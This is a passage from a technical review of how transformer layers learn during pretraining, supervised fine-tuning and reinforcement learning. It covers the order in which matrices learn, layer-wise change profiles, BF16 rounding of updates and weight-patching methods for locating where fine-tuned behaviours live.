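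Two-layer transformers solve this with an induction head. A head in the first layer copies the previous token's identity into each position. A head in the second layer then finds the position that follows the earlier trigger and outputs the token there. With fixed triggers, two-layer models reached over 99% accuracy, compared with about 55% for one-layer models.

To study the order of learning, Bietti and colleagues froze most weights at random values and trained three matrices: the second layer's output matrix, the second layer's attention matrix and the first layer's attention matrix. They treated each as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors:

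W = Σ αᵢⱼ · vⱼ uᵢᵀ

If the vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, multiplying W by uᵢ returns mostly the vⱼ stored with it, so the researchers could check how many of the correct pairs each matrix had learned. This count is more informative than the distance from the final weights, which can shrink without the matrix learning anything useful.

They then froze some matrices for the first 300 steps. The attention matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had learned, but the output matrix could learn the right pairs with attention still spread evenly. The second layer's attention was also easier to learn before the first layer's than after it. Accuracy was still poor with only the output matrix trained, so a matrix can learn its part of a mechanism well before the behaviour appears.

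Bietti and colleagues also proved that one gradient step on each matrix, in this top-down order, is enough to build the mechanism. The proof assumes a single trigger, unlimited data and simplified attention, and calculates the loss only at the trigger's second appearance. It doesn't show that other orders fail or that ordinary training follows this one, and the evidence on those points comes from the freezing experiments.

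*Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) proves a different order for a related task and a differently built two-layer transformer. The model first selects which earlier tokens matter, then the heads that copy those tokens specialise, and finally the last attention parameter grows. The copying heads therefore develop before the final attention step, the opposite of what Bietti and colleagues found. Even similar mechanisms do not seem to develop in a single order.

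### Small starting weights

A more general reason for attention's late start applies when all the weights begin close to zero. Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, analysed a one-layer transformer with random starting weights of size ε. The largest weight-dependent term in the loss contains a product of three weights, one from the value matrix (which determines what a head copies) and two from the feed-forward part. It does not contain the query and key matrices, which determine where the head attends, because attention scores near zero make the head average its inputs almost evenly.

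The query and key matrices first appear in a term with five small factors, so their gradients are of order ε⁴, while those for the value matrix are of order ε². If ε is 0.01, the query and key gradients are about 10,000 times smaller, and these matrices hardly move until the others have grown. Chen and Luo derived the early stage mathematically, but their results for later stages depend on assumptions about the weights, which they tested in experiments. They saw the same two stages in transformers with several layers.

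In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a similar model that also learns its token embeddings. The embeddings and the output matrix grew together, while the attention weights barely changed at first and then grew exponentially. The embeddings are the farthest part from the output, so distance from the output cannot explain the order in general. A matrix is delayed because its effect depends on other weights that are still close to zero.

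Attention then took time to settle. It first concentrated on frequent tokens, later spread out again as the embeddings adapted, and then a new cycle could begin. Chen and colleagues found similar cycles on two collections of real text.

### How upper layers correct lower ones

Upper layers can also improve what lower layers have already learned. In *Backward Feature Correction* (2020), Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate this with the target

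x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

A lower layer could learn the simple part, x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and an upper layer could build the complicated part from it. But a lower layer trained alone fits a polynomial of degree four to the whole target, so it may learn (x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, which wrongly includes x₃. Once the upper layer has learned the complicated part, that part no longer contributes to the error, and the lower layer can drop the x₃ term.

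Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, in a class of networks whose neurons square their inputs, training later layers reduces the errors in earlier layers' features. If successive layers contribute 1, 0.1 and 0.01 to the target, training only the first layer leaves a squared error of order 0.01 in its features. Training the second layer as well reduces that error to order 0.0001. The proof uses a modified training method and requires each layer to contribute much less than the one before.

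An experiment with AlexNet, an image classifier, showed the same effect in a more realistic network. When only the first layer was training, its features stopped improving within 80 passes through the data, then improved again when the other layers began to train too. In further experiments on image classifiers, training the layers strictly one at a time gave lower accuracy than training them together.

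Raghu and colleagues gained accuracy with freeze training, which stops updating the early layers first. All layers are updated together before the lowest one is frozen, so the early layers still have time to receive corrections from the layers above. The early layers may settle soon partly because the upper layers have already started to learn.

### Starting first and settling first

Most of the transformer theory describes which part starts learning first, but the checkpoint studies found that early layers tend to settle first. Both can be true in the same run, since a part that starts early may have to keep adjusting while its input changes. In Han and Ghoshdastidar's even-pairs experiment, the output weights led at the start, but attention finished before they did.

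*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) suggests how this could work in deeper networks. Grokking is a delay between memorising the training examples and generalising to new ones. Tian proves that in a two-layer network, the top layer fits the labels using the hidden layer's random features, and as it does, the error signal it passes down comes to reflect the labels. Only then can the hidden layer learn useful features. In experiments on modular addition, the output weights had large updates first, followed by the hidden weights.

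In a deeper stack, once the output layer had started to learn, a usable signal would pass down through the random upper layers to the lowest hidden layer. That layer would learn next, because it is the only hidden layer with a meaningful input, the data itself. Its output would then give the second layer a meaningful input, and learning would continue upwards layer by layer. Tian derives this part informally, assuming that the hidden layers are still random when the process begins.

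In the two-weight network, which weight settles first depends on how settling is measured, because u has a shorter distance to move than v. By absolute distance, u settles first, coming within 0.1 of its final value at step 10, while v does so at step 12. By share of total movement, v settles first, completing 90% at step 13, while u takes until step 16.

*Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* mentions that early layers may also converge faster because the loss is smoother with respect to their weights. It adds that some of the proposed explanations contradict one another.

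### From shallow models to deep ones

Large transformers differ from these models in a way that weakens any strict order between layers. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the error signal also has a direct path back:

δ_(ℓ−1) = δ_ℓ + J_ℓᵀ · δ_ℓ

J_ℓ describes how the layer's computation responds to its input. Even if that computation contributes nothing at first, the first term carries the signal down unchanged. The stream also carries the token embeddings up to every layer, so the upper layers receive meaningful input from the start. Within a layer, however, the query and key matrices affect the output only through the value and output matrices. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect an order among the matrices inside each layer than among the layers.

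*Learning to Read Out* found early peaks in Pythia's unembedding. These are some evidence that the output end of a larger model starts learning early, but they do not show that the last transformer layer starts before the first.

Two-layer models also cannot show how distant layers affect each other. *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* (2026) altered one layer at a time in five-layer networks and measured how the others responded. Late in training, neighbouring layers responded most. Early in training, when the theory predicts the clearest order of learning, the responses were small and had no stable relation to the distance between layers.

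Some theoretical results do not test whether layers learn from the bottom up, though they seem to support it. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) analyses networks that train one layer at a time, so the order is part of the setup. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) finds that deeper features need more data to learn than shallow ones, which does not show that they are learned later in a training run. Stages of learning also need not correspond to layers. *Disentangling Feature Structure* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer learns simple features before more complex ones.

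Fine-tuning fits the conditions of these theorems even less well, because most of them assume that training starts from zero, very small or random weights. A pretrained model's layers already receive meaningful inputs and error signals, so the delays described here should largely disappear, except the one between LoRA's two matrices. If fine-tuning changes late layers more than early ones, the order in which layers learn from scratch is unlikely to be the main reason.

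## Which layers change most in fine-tuning, and why?

Fine-tuning usually changes the activations of late layers more than those of early ones. Researchers first saw this pattern in BERT, where Merchant and colleagues found in 2020 that the later layers' representations changed more. Developers rely on the same pattern when they train only the later layers. But as Billa notes, nearly all the tests used BERT and its relatives, and they mostly reported which layers changed more, not by how much. They also did not establish whether late layers changed more simply because training gave them larger updates.

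### Fine-tuning fifteen models

Billa fine-tuned 15 models, with 110 million to 6.9 billion weights, in a total of 240 runs. Thirteen were transformers. The other two, Mamba and RWKV, have no attention and instead carry forward a running summary of the text. Some runs continued language modelling, in which the model predicts missing or upcoming words. Others used SimCSE or Barlow Twins, two contrastive objectives that train a model to represent two versions of the same sentence similarly.

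In the main experiment, 190 runs used ordinary training in five variants:

- learning rates that fall by 5% with each layer towards the input
- the same learning rate everywhere
- LoRA in every layer
- frozen normalisation weights
- a frozen bottom half of the network

Billa fitted a straight line to the change at seven depths in each of the 190 runs, and the line rose towards the output in 189 of them. The exception was CodeGen-350M, a model for writing code, which had a slope of −0.03 under Barlow Twins with frozen normalisation weights. The change also rose towards the output in six larger models. For next-word prediction, the slope hardly depended on size, staying between 0.18 and 0.22 in OPT models from 125 million to 6.7 billion weights.

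The count of 189 slightly overstates the evidence, because in 38 of the runs Billa froze the bottom half of the network, which almost guarantees a rising profile. A positive slope also doesn't mean that the last layer changed most. When Pythia-160m trained on SimCSE, the Procrustes distance was between 1.14 and 1.18 at depths from 0.40 to 0.90, but only 0.57 at the last layer. The slope was still positive, at 0.418, because the layer nearest the input changed least.

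The last layer's share of the change depends heavily on the architecture. In sequential blocks, attention adds its result to the residual stream before the MLP reads it. In parallel blocks, both read the same stream and add their results together. Encoders such as BERT use context from both directions, while decoders use only earlier tokens.

| Model | Type | Share of change in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
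| OPT-125m | Decoder, sequential blocks | 100% |
| GPT-2 medium | Decoder, sequential blocks | 98% |
| Mamba-130m | State-space model | 69% |
| RWKV-169m | Recurrent network | 57% |
| BERT-large | Encoder | 57% |
| CodeGen-350M | Decoder, parallel blocks | 56% |
| Pythia-160m | Decoder, parallel blocks | 47% |
| BERT-base | Encoder | 41% |
| RoBERTa-base | Encoder | 37% |

Each percentage is one depth's share of the total CKA change across the seven sampled depths, averaged over objectives and training variants. CKA makes the change look more concentrated than Procrustes distance does, partly because 1 − CKA grows roughly with the square of Procrustes distance when that distance is small. When OPT-125m continued training on next-word prediction, the last layer's share of the change was 100% by CKA but 56% by Procrustes distance.

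The objective mainly affects how steeply the profile rises. Before fine-tuning, Billa calculated how each objective would push on the last layer's activations and compared this with how the pretraining objective pushed on them. In eight of nine models, objectives that pushed in less familiar ways tended to produce steeper profiles. BERT-base had its steepest profile, with a slope of 1.09, when it learned to judge whether one sentence follows another. BERT already had an output for this task, but it answered "yes" for 88% of the inputs when the correct answer was "yes" for only half. Most examples therefore pushed the last layer in the same direction.

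### Equal steps at every layer

A rising profile could have several causes. Late layers may receive larger updates, or the new task may mostly require changes near the output. Changes can also accumulate in the residual stream from layer to layer. To test the effect of update size, Billa repeated some runs with a control called equal-step:

1. Save a copy of the weights.
2. Let the optimiser take an ordinary training step.
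3. For each layer, calculate the relative weight change in that step, ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖.
4. Rescale the layer's step so that this ratio is exactly 0.001, keep its direction the same, and continue with the next batch.

As a formula, with ΔW the optimiser's own step:

W_new = W_old + 0.001 · (‖W_old‖ / ‖ΔW‖) · ΔW

Suppose two layers both have weights of norm 100, and the optimiser takes a step of norm 0.02 in the early layer and 0.4 in the late one. The control multiplies the early step by 5 and the late step by 0.25, so both have a norm of 0.1. If larger updates were the only reason for the rising profile, it should become flat.

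| Model | Blocks | Objective | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | Next word | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | SimCSE | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| BERT-base | Sequential | SimCSE | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | Next word | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | Next word | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | Next word | 0.272 | 0.160 |
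| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | SimCSE | 0.397 | −0.146 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | Next word | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | Next word | 0.174 | 0.265 |

The slope disappeared in some runs and grew in others. Among the five smaller models, it stayed positive in 10 of 12 runs with sequential blocks, but was clearly positive in only 2 of 8 runs with parallel blocks. The slope also depended on the training objective. In the four small decoders, it stayed clearly positive in 6 of 8 language-modelling runs and 2 of 8 contrastive runs.

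The larger models do not support a simple rule linking block design to slope. Pythia's slope for next-word prediction rose from zero at 160 million weights to 0.265 at 1.4 billion, while OPT's fell from 0.296 to 0.099. Pythia, the parallel model, therefore had the flatter profile at the smaller size but the steeper one at the larger size. The models also differ in their pretraining data and in how they split text into tokens, so a proper test would vary only the block design.

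In decoders trained with contrastive objectives, the early layers receive almost no gradient, so their updates are tiny and mostly noise. The control scales these updates up to the same relative size as those in every other layer. The early layers then change a lot, but probably not because they are learning anything useful for the task.

The slope can also be misleading about how concentrated the change is. In GPT-2's next-word runs, the last layer changed 5.4 times as much as the layer at depth 0.90 under ordinary training, but only 3.5 times as much with equal steps, so larger late updates seem to explain part of GPT-2's concentration. The slope still increased with equal steps because every layer changed more, although Billa had chosen the ratio of 0.001 to keep the total change about the same. When Pythia-160m's slope was zero, its distance still rose from 0.37 near the input to 0.96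 at depth 0.40, then fell to 0.48 at the last layer.

Billa concludes that the rising profile has several causes, whose mix depends on the architecture, objective and model size. This seems right, but a slope that remains under the control does not show that late layers have more to learn. The control makes the weight changes equal across layers, but their effects still accumulate through the network, so activations near the output may still differ more.

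The study gives little direct evidence about how developers adapt chatbots. It included no instruction tuning (training on example requests and answers) or reinforcement learning from human feedback, and all the training text came from Wikipedia. Billa applied the control to only seven models, and used it on the two larger ones only when training them on next-word prediction.

### Weight changes in supervised fine-tuning

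Comparing weights directly removes the effect of accumulation. Even then, later layers often change more in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that weight change in OLMo2-13B was small in the early layers and climbed steadily after the midpoint. The largest changes may not be the most useful, however. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) found that gains in accuracy correlated most strongly with weight change about 60% of the way through the network.

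Parts of the same layer also change by different amounts. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion weights. In all three, the MLPs had changed more on average than the attention parts.

When a model learns a new language, much of the change can be at the two ends of the network. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on 200,000 Tibetan texts and then on 50,000 instruction examples. The token embeddings and the output matrix changed most, followed by MLP matrices in layers 21 to 26. Large changes to the embeddings and output matrix make sense for a language with its own script, but the size of these matrices, which are usually much larger than the others, probably exaggerates the result. They compared the total norm of each matrix's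 change, and if every entry changes by the same amount, the change to a matrix with nine times as many entries has three times the norm.

Which layers change most can depend on the training setup. In another language study, *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026) trained only neurons that respond selectively to particular languages. Most of these neurons were in the upper layers. The largest updates were also in the later layers, in the matrices that write the MLPs' results to the residual stream.

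### When most of the update is outside the layers

In one fine-tuned tutoring model, most of the update was outside the layers. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen3-32B to plan sequences of five learning activities. They built the training examples to maximise a score for how well each activity suits the learner. Because the score rated each activity separately, the highest-scoring plan repeated the same choices five times.

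The fine-tuned model repeated its choices in every test case. It had also memorised the wording of the training examples, which drew their descriptions from a bank of 100 phrases. In the 30 cases that teachers rated, 748 of the model's 750 descriptions were word-for-word copies.

The output projection (also called the unembedding) held between 75% and 93% of the update's energy, or squared norm. The change per entry was also 18 to 30 times larger there than in any of the 64 layers, so the projection's size does not explain its share. The energy within the layers was spread almost evenly, with each quarter of the network holding between 23% and 31% of it.

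Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz then trained four versions on more varied examples, each correcting only one kind of decision. The output projection's share fell to between 66% and 80% in three of them and to 41% in the fourth. They conclude that a task the model can do by producing fixed phrases mostly changes the output projection, while a more demanding one changes more of the network. The results fit this explanation, but they come from only one training run per version, and the varied examples also required a smaller correction.

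Billa's profiles could not have shown an update like this one, because they stop at the last layer's activations, before the output projection. Many LoRA setups also freeze the output projection, so any change has to happen in the layers.

### How rounding hides small updates

The number format of the released model also affects which weights appear to have changed. Developers often store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values is roughly 0.4% to 0.8% of a weight's size. An update smaller than half that gap disappears when the software rounds the weight to the nearest value it can store.

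Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured this loss in Nemotron-3.5, an Nvidia model with 120 billion weights. They used LoRA to reduce its mistakes in long coding tasks, such as repeating a step that had already failed. The median update to a weight was 1.5% of the gap between neighbouring BF16 values. They added the update to the original weights, rounded the result, and compared the size of the change that survived with the size of the full update. They did this for the BF16 version and for Nvidia's smaller release, which stores most of these parts in 8 bits and the shared experts (MLPs that process every token) in 4 bits.

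| Part of the model | Norm of full update | Surviving in BF16 | Surviving in the smaller release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.029 | 34% | 12% |
| Mamba input matrices | 0.094 | 32% | 8% |
| Shared experts | 0.074 | 37% | 0% |
| All of these | 0.123 | 34% | 7% |

In BF16, every part lost about the same share of its update, so the pattern of change survived fairly well. In the smaller release, the shared experts were identical to the originals, even though they had received the second-largest update. Someone comparing only those two copies would wrongly conclude that training had not changed the shared experts.

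Rounding to BF16 changes the update's direction as well as its size. Whether a weight moves depends on how large its update is relative to the weight, regardless of how much the update matters for the task. Only 2.6% of the weights had updates of at least half the gap between adjacent BF16 values, and the change that survived rounding had a cosine similarity of about 0.26 with the full update. Small updates also lose a larger share of their norm, with 7% surviving after 5 training steps compared with 34% after 100.

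Sandha and colleagues rounded the weights at every training step and calculated the loss on the rounded model, so that training could adapt to the reduced precision. The released BF16 model scored 69.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents, up from 60.7 for the original. Its adapted weights had changed by only 0.003% of their size, so a very small change in weights can clearly affect behaviour.

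### Weight changes in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model typically generates its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after RL. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over the layers, and only the normalisation weights hardly changed. The study also counts direct preference optimisation (DPO) as RL, though DPO trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers.

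Much of this difference comes from rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) finds that RL gradients reach nearly all the weights, but most of the resulting steps are smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, too small to change it in BF16. The learning rate therefore has a large effect. In one DPO setup in *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026), training left 99% of the weights exactly the same at a low learning rate and almost none at a rate 100 times higher.

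The number of weights that appear to change also depends on how changes are counted. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For a weight of 0.001, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.000008 apart, so a real change of one step would not count. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a threshold that scales with the weight, and found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same under RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% under supervised training. The gap is still large, but RL changed more weights than the earlier count suggested.

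One count shows no gap. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of the weights changed in every version of Qwen3-14B it examined, including one trained with RL. Zhu and colleagues found that 32% had changed in an RL-trained model of the same size and family. Differences in number format, or in the threshold for counting a weight as changed, might explain the disagreement.

Most of these studies compare public models that differ in their data and amount of training as well as in the training method. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) offers a closer comparison because it used both supervised training and RL to teach models to predict the results of an agent's actions. Supervised training changed a larger share of the weights than RL did, in both the attention and MLP matrices.

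RL and supervised training also seem to produce different profiles. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the changed weights in each layer of several models with 7 billion weights. Under RL, the amount of change was fairly steady from layer to layer, and the embeddings and output projection changed little, whereas supervised training changed the output projection substantially. However, *How and Why LLMs Generalize* found a slightly larger maximum change in the output projection under RL than under one form of supervised training, so this difference may not be general. A count also treats a weight that moved by one rounding step the same as one that moved by fifty.

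Gradients show a similar pattern. Sawant (2026), in *When Gradient Importance Lies*, trained the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics problems with GRPO, an RL method that compares several answers to the same question. The layer with the largest gradients had only 2.17 times the gradient of the layer with the smallest. Layers 9 to 18 had 43% of the total, compared with 36% under an even split. For supervised training, Sawant cites earlier work in which the top 30% of layers had more than 80% of the gradient. But the RL result comes from one run of one model, with no supervised run on the same data for comparison.

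Sawant also found that the LoRA setup itself affects the profile. When layers were randomly given LoRA matrices of different sizes, those with larger matrices received a larger share of the gradient, and the correlation between matrix rank and gradient share was 0.97. A peak in the gradient profile may therefore show only which layers had more trainable weights.

Under RL, activations can change most in the middle layers even when weight changes are spread across the network. In another GRPO experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that activations changed most around layer 12 and less in the early and late layers. This differs from Billa's profiles, which rise toward the later layers. Late layers can still be necessary for RL to improve a model. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that freezing them during RL removed the gains in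 models that process both images and text.

Zhu and colleagues compared which weights RL had changed in the 13th layer of five models, all trained from the same starting model but with different data and methods. For each pair of models, they divided the number of weights changed in both by the number changed in at least one. This ratio averaged between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The extra overlap disappeared when they rotated the starting weights in a way that left the model's behaviour the same. Where RL changes the weights therefore seems to depend partly on how pretraining happened to arrange them, and not only on what RL teaches.

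The direction of the changes does not clearly identify what a model learned either. Wu and colleagues studied two pairs of RL models, all trained on mathematics, and found that the weight updates within each pair were nearly at right angles in almost every layer.

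## Are the layers that change most the ones that matter?

An accurate change profile can still lead an auditor to the wrong layers if the amount of change is a poor guide to causal importance. Li and colleagues measured both in the same fine-tuned models to test how well they match.

### Comparing change with importance

Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. The tasks were sentiment classification (Yelp and SST-2), question answering (SQuAD and CoQA) and English-to-French translation (KDE4 and Tatoeba). At each layer they measured the change in attention, the change in CKA, and how well the logit lens could recover the right answer before and after training.

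To measure importance, they used edge attribution patching, the gradient approximation described earlier, on the fine-tuned models. It treats the network as a graph, in which an edge connects the output of one component, such as an attention head or an MLP, to the input of a later one. Each edge gets a score that estimates how much the model's performance depends on what passes along it:

S(u→v) = | average over inputs x of ∇L · (a_v(x) − a_v(x′)) |

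Here x′ is a corrupted version of the input x, and a_v(x) − a_v(x′) is the difference that corrupting component u makes to the input of component v. L is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the strongest wrong one, and the gradient ∇L measures how sensitive L is to that input. If corruption shifts a head's input by 2 units and each unit changes L by 0.3, the edge scores 0.6. An edge with a larger shift of 10 units scores only 0.1 if each unit changes L by 0.01.

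The corrupted inputs lacked the information the task requires. For sentiment, Li and colleagues masked the words that conveyed it, such as "tedious" in a film review. For question answering they masked the answer in the passage, and for translation they masked the whole English sentence. They then kept the 400 highest-scoring edges and added up the scores in each layer. The models kept at least 90% of their performance with every other edge set to zero.

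In a check with actual patching, corrupting the 400 edges the method selected lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The method therefore finds edges that matter more than most, but the gap varies a lot, from 38 percentage points for translation in Llama-3.2-1B to only 13 for the same task in GPT-2.

The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, and many layers had almost none. Li and colleagues measured this with a normalised entropy, which is 1 when the scores are spread evenly over the layers and 0 when one layer has them all. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 for importance and was substantially higher for attention change. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones with the most important edges. The largest changes measured by CKA were in roughly the last tenth of the network. Li and colleagues conclude that the amount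 of change is only weakly correlated with causal importance.

This conclusion rests on layer-by-layer plots and entropies, without a correlation coefficient for the two profiles. The importance scores also measure something slightly different from what an auditor would want to know. They compare intact and corrupted inputs within the fine-tuned model, so they identify everything the task uses, including parts that worked the same way before fine-tuning. For example, a layer that processes English words is essential for translation even if fine-tuning never changed it. Some mismatch between change and importance is therefore a result of how the comparison is made.

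Li and colleagues also tested whether changing the important components has consequences. Fine-tuning a model on one task usually made it worse at a second task, and the damage tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more of their important edges. They then froze the shared components and repeated the fine-tuning. In all nine cases they tried, the model did better on the second task than after ordinary fine-tuning, by between 2% and 84%. However, they did not compare this with freezing random components, and freezing any large part of a network would probably reduce such damage.

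The tasks were narrow, with short answers that are easy to score, and the largest model had 7 billion weights. Li and colleagues list both as limitations. None of the tasks resembles a disposition, which would affect answers to many kinds of prompt.

### Training only some of the layers

If how much the weights change showed where a model needs to learn, training only the layers that change most should work well. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* tested this on OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In OLMo2-13B, weight change increases towards the output. The researchers divided each network into five equal segments and put LoRA matrices in only some of them, keeping the number of trainable weights about the same. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the segments counted from the input.

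| Model | LoRA in all layers | Best middle setting | Segments trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 28% | 37.5% | Second |
| OLMo2-13B | 27% | 30% | Second to fourth |
| OLMo2-32B | 29% | 32% | Second and third |

Training only one end of the network worked badly. The first segment alone gave 22% in the 13B model, and the last segment alone gave 13.5% in the 1B model, against 19% for LoRA in all layers. The paper reports a largest gain of 10.2%, but its two accuracies for OLMo2-7B differ by 9.5 percentage points. The larger models gained only three points. Picking the best of several settings after seeing the scores also exaggerates the advantage. Oddly, the 32B model's best score was below the 7B model's.

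Dividing the network more finely gives clearer evidence against training the last layers. The researchers split OLMo2-13B into ten segments and tested it on ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hateful text. Accuracy rose from 45.0% when they trained the first segment to 47.7% for the fifth, then fell to 38.2% for the tenth. Training the tenth segment gave the lowest accuracy, even though ordinary fine-tuning changed the weights most there.

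The researchers also swapped blocks of layers between the original and fine-tuned models. In OLMo2-13B, the swaps changed scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by at most 0.3 percentage points, too little to show which block matters.

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, produced 1,070 fine-tuned models from 12 base models of about 7 billion weights each, using ten datasets of general instructions, code, mathematics and standard language tasks. For each relative depth, they correlated the amount of weight change with the gain in accuracy across the fine-tuned models. Weights changed more towards the output, but the amount of change correlated most strongly with the gain in accuracy at a relative depth of 0.6.

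These two results are compatible. Suppose every training run changes layer 30 by about 2%, while the change in layer 19 ranges from 0.5% to 1.5% and is larger in the runs that improve most. Layer 30 always changes more, but only the change in layer 19 helps predict which runs improve most. From around the same depth of 0.6 onward, the fine-tuned models' activations also varied in more independent directions than the base models' did.

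The correlation does not show that changes in the middle layers caused the gains. A dataset that suits a model could both improve its accuracy and change its middle layers. The LoRA experiments give better evidence of cause because the researchers chose which layers to train. However, the best segment to train in OLMo2-7B lay between relative depths of 0.2 and 0.4, so the two studies' results agree on the middle of the network but not on a particular place within it.

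Which layers are best to train also depends on what the model is learning. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) restricted LoRA to an early, middle or late quarter of the layers in Llama-3.1-8B and taught the model five kinds of material. They tested whether it learned each item, could use it in new contexts, and could avoid using it where it did not apply.

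For the meanings of invented words, training only the early quarter of the layers worked almost as well as training every layer (97.2% against 99.7%). With only the early quarter trained, the model also correctly held back on 68.0% of control prompts, compared with 39.7% when every layer was trained. But it could use the words in new contexts only about 41% of the time, compared with 84.9%. For facts, training the late quarter worked better than training the early or middle quarter. For causal rules and multi-step procedures, training the middle quarter carried over to new cases better than training the early or late quarter.

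Behavioural rules, which require a certain response in a certain context, are the case closest to an auditor's problem. Training the late layers was best for teaching the response, while training the middle layers was best for teaching when to withhold it. These patterns mostly remained when Ramnauth and Scassellati equalised the number of trainable weights, and most of the main comparisons held in five model families.

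The LoRA experiments all identify layers where it works well to teach a model something. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer, and it may not put a behaviour in the layers where training restricted to certain layers would learn it best. Finding out what ordinary fine-tuning did requires a method that starts from the trained weights.

### Moving trained weights into the original model

*Weight Patching* introduces a method that copies one component's weights from the trained model into the original model, then runs the same input through the patched model. If the new behaviour appears, the changes to that component were enough to produce it. Activation patching cannot establish this, because a component's activations may carry a change that arose earlier in the network.

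In the four-layer network from the first section, patching only what a layer adds attributed a third of the effect to each of layers 3 and 4, although only layer 1 had changed. Moving layer 1's trained weight into the original network reproduces the new output of 2.97. Moving the other three layers' weights has no effect, because they are the same in both networks.

The researchers applied the method to pairs of original and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion weights. They used six instructions that software can check, such as writing the whole answer in capital letters. A single transplanted component rarely alters a long answer in a way that is easy to score, so they looked for a signal inside the model instead. They ran the tuned model with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in the residual stream. The resulting direction represents the state of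 following that instruction. The score for component c is then

E(c) = (F(original with c's trained weights) − F(original)) / (F(tuned) − F(original))

F measures how closely the stream points in that direction. A score of 1 means the transplant alone brings the original model to the tuned model's state, and 0 means the transplant has no effect.

On the capital-letters task, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly picked out single MLP neurons in the early layers, with little overlap between the two. Disabling the middle heads badly damaged the behaviour, but transplanting them into the original model restored little of it. Disabling the early neurons also damaged the behaviour, and transplanting them restored much more of it.

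The researchers interpret this as a sequence in which early neurons create a signal that represents the instruction, middle heads collect it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into words. To check the first link, they traced which neurons supply the 20 most important heads. On average, about 35% of those neurons were also on the weight-patching list. This supports the proposed sequence but leaves much of what the heads receive unexplained.

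Testing every neuron exactly takes a long time, about 20 days for the 13B model on three graphics cards. A gradient approximation takes 28 seconds:

E(c) ≈ Σ Δθ · (∂F/∂θ) / (F(tuned) − F(original))

For each weight in the component, the approximation multiplies the change, Δθ, by how strongly F responds to that weight, then sums the results. It found 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the 3B model but only 49% in the 13B model, so it is more useful for listing candidates than for a final answer.

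Like activation patching, weight patching needs an example of the behaviour, which an auditor may not have. The researchers also had to leave out most of the instructions in their source dataset because the directions for them were too weak to use. The score, like other sufficiency tests, also misses behaviours that need two components together.

The reverse transplant puts original weights back into the fine-tuned model. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues did this with groups of neighbouring layers in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), and measured how much the model's error on the new task rose. They tested five models, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The error rose most when they replaced the layers where the original model's activations changed most sharply from one layer to the next. Training only these layers also reduced the error faster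 than training only other layers.

This is the most favourable result for predicting importance from a profile, but the profile that worked compares neighbouring layers within the original model, not the same layer before and after training. Liu and colleagues describe the layers as the ones that fine-tuning modifies most, although their replacement test measures dependence on the changes, not their size. The ranking of layers was also similar across datasets for the same model, so an auditor may learn more from it about the base model than about what the model learned from the extra training.

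### Layers that mathematics depends on

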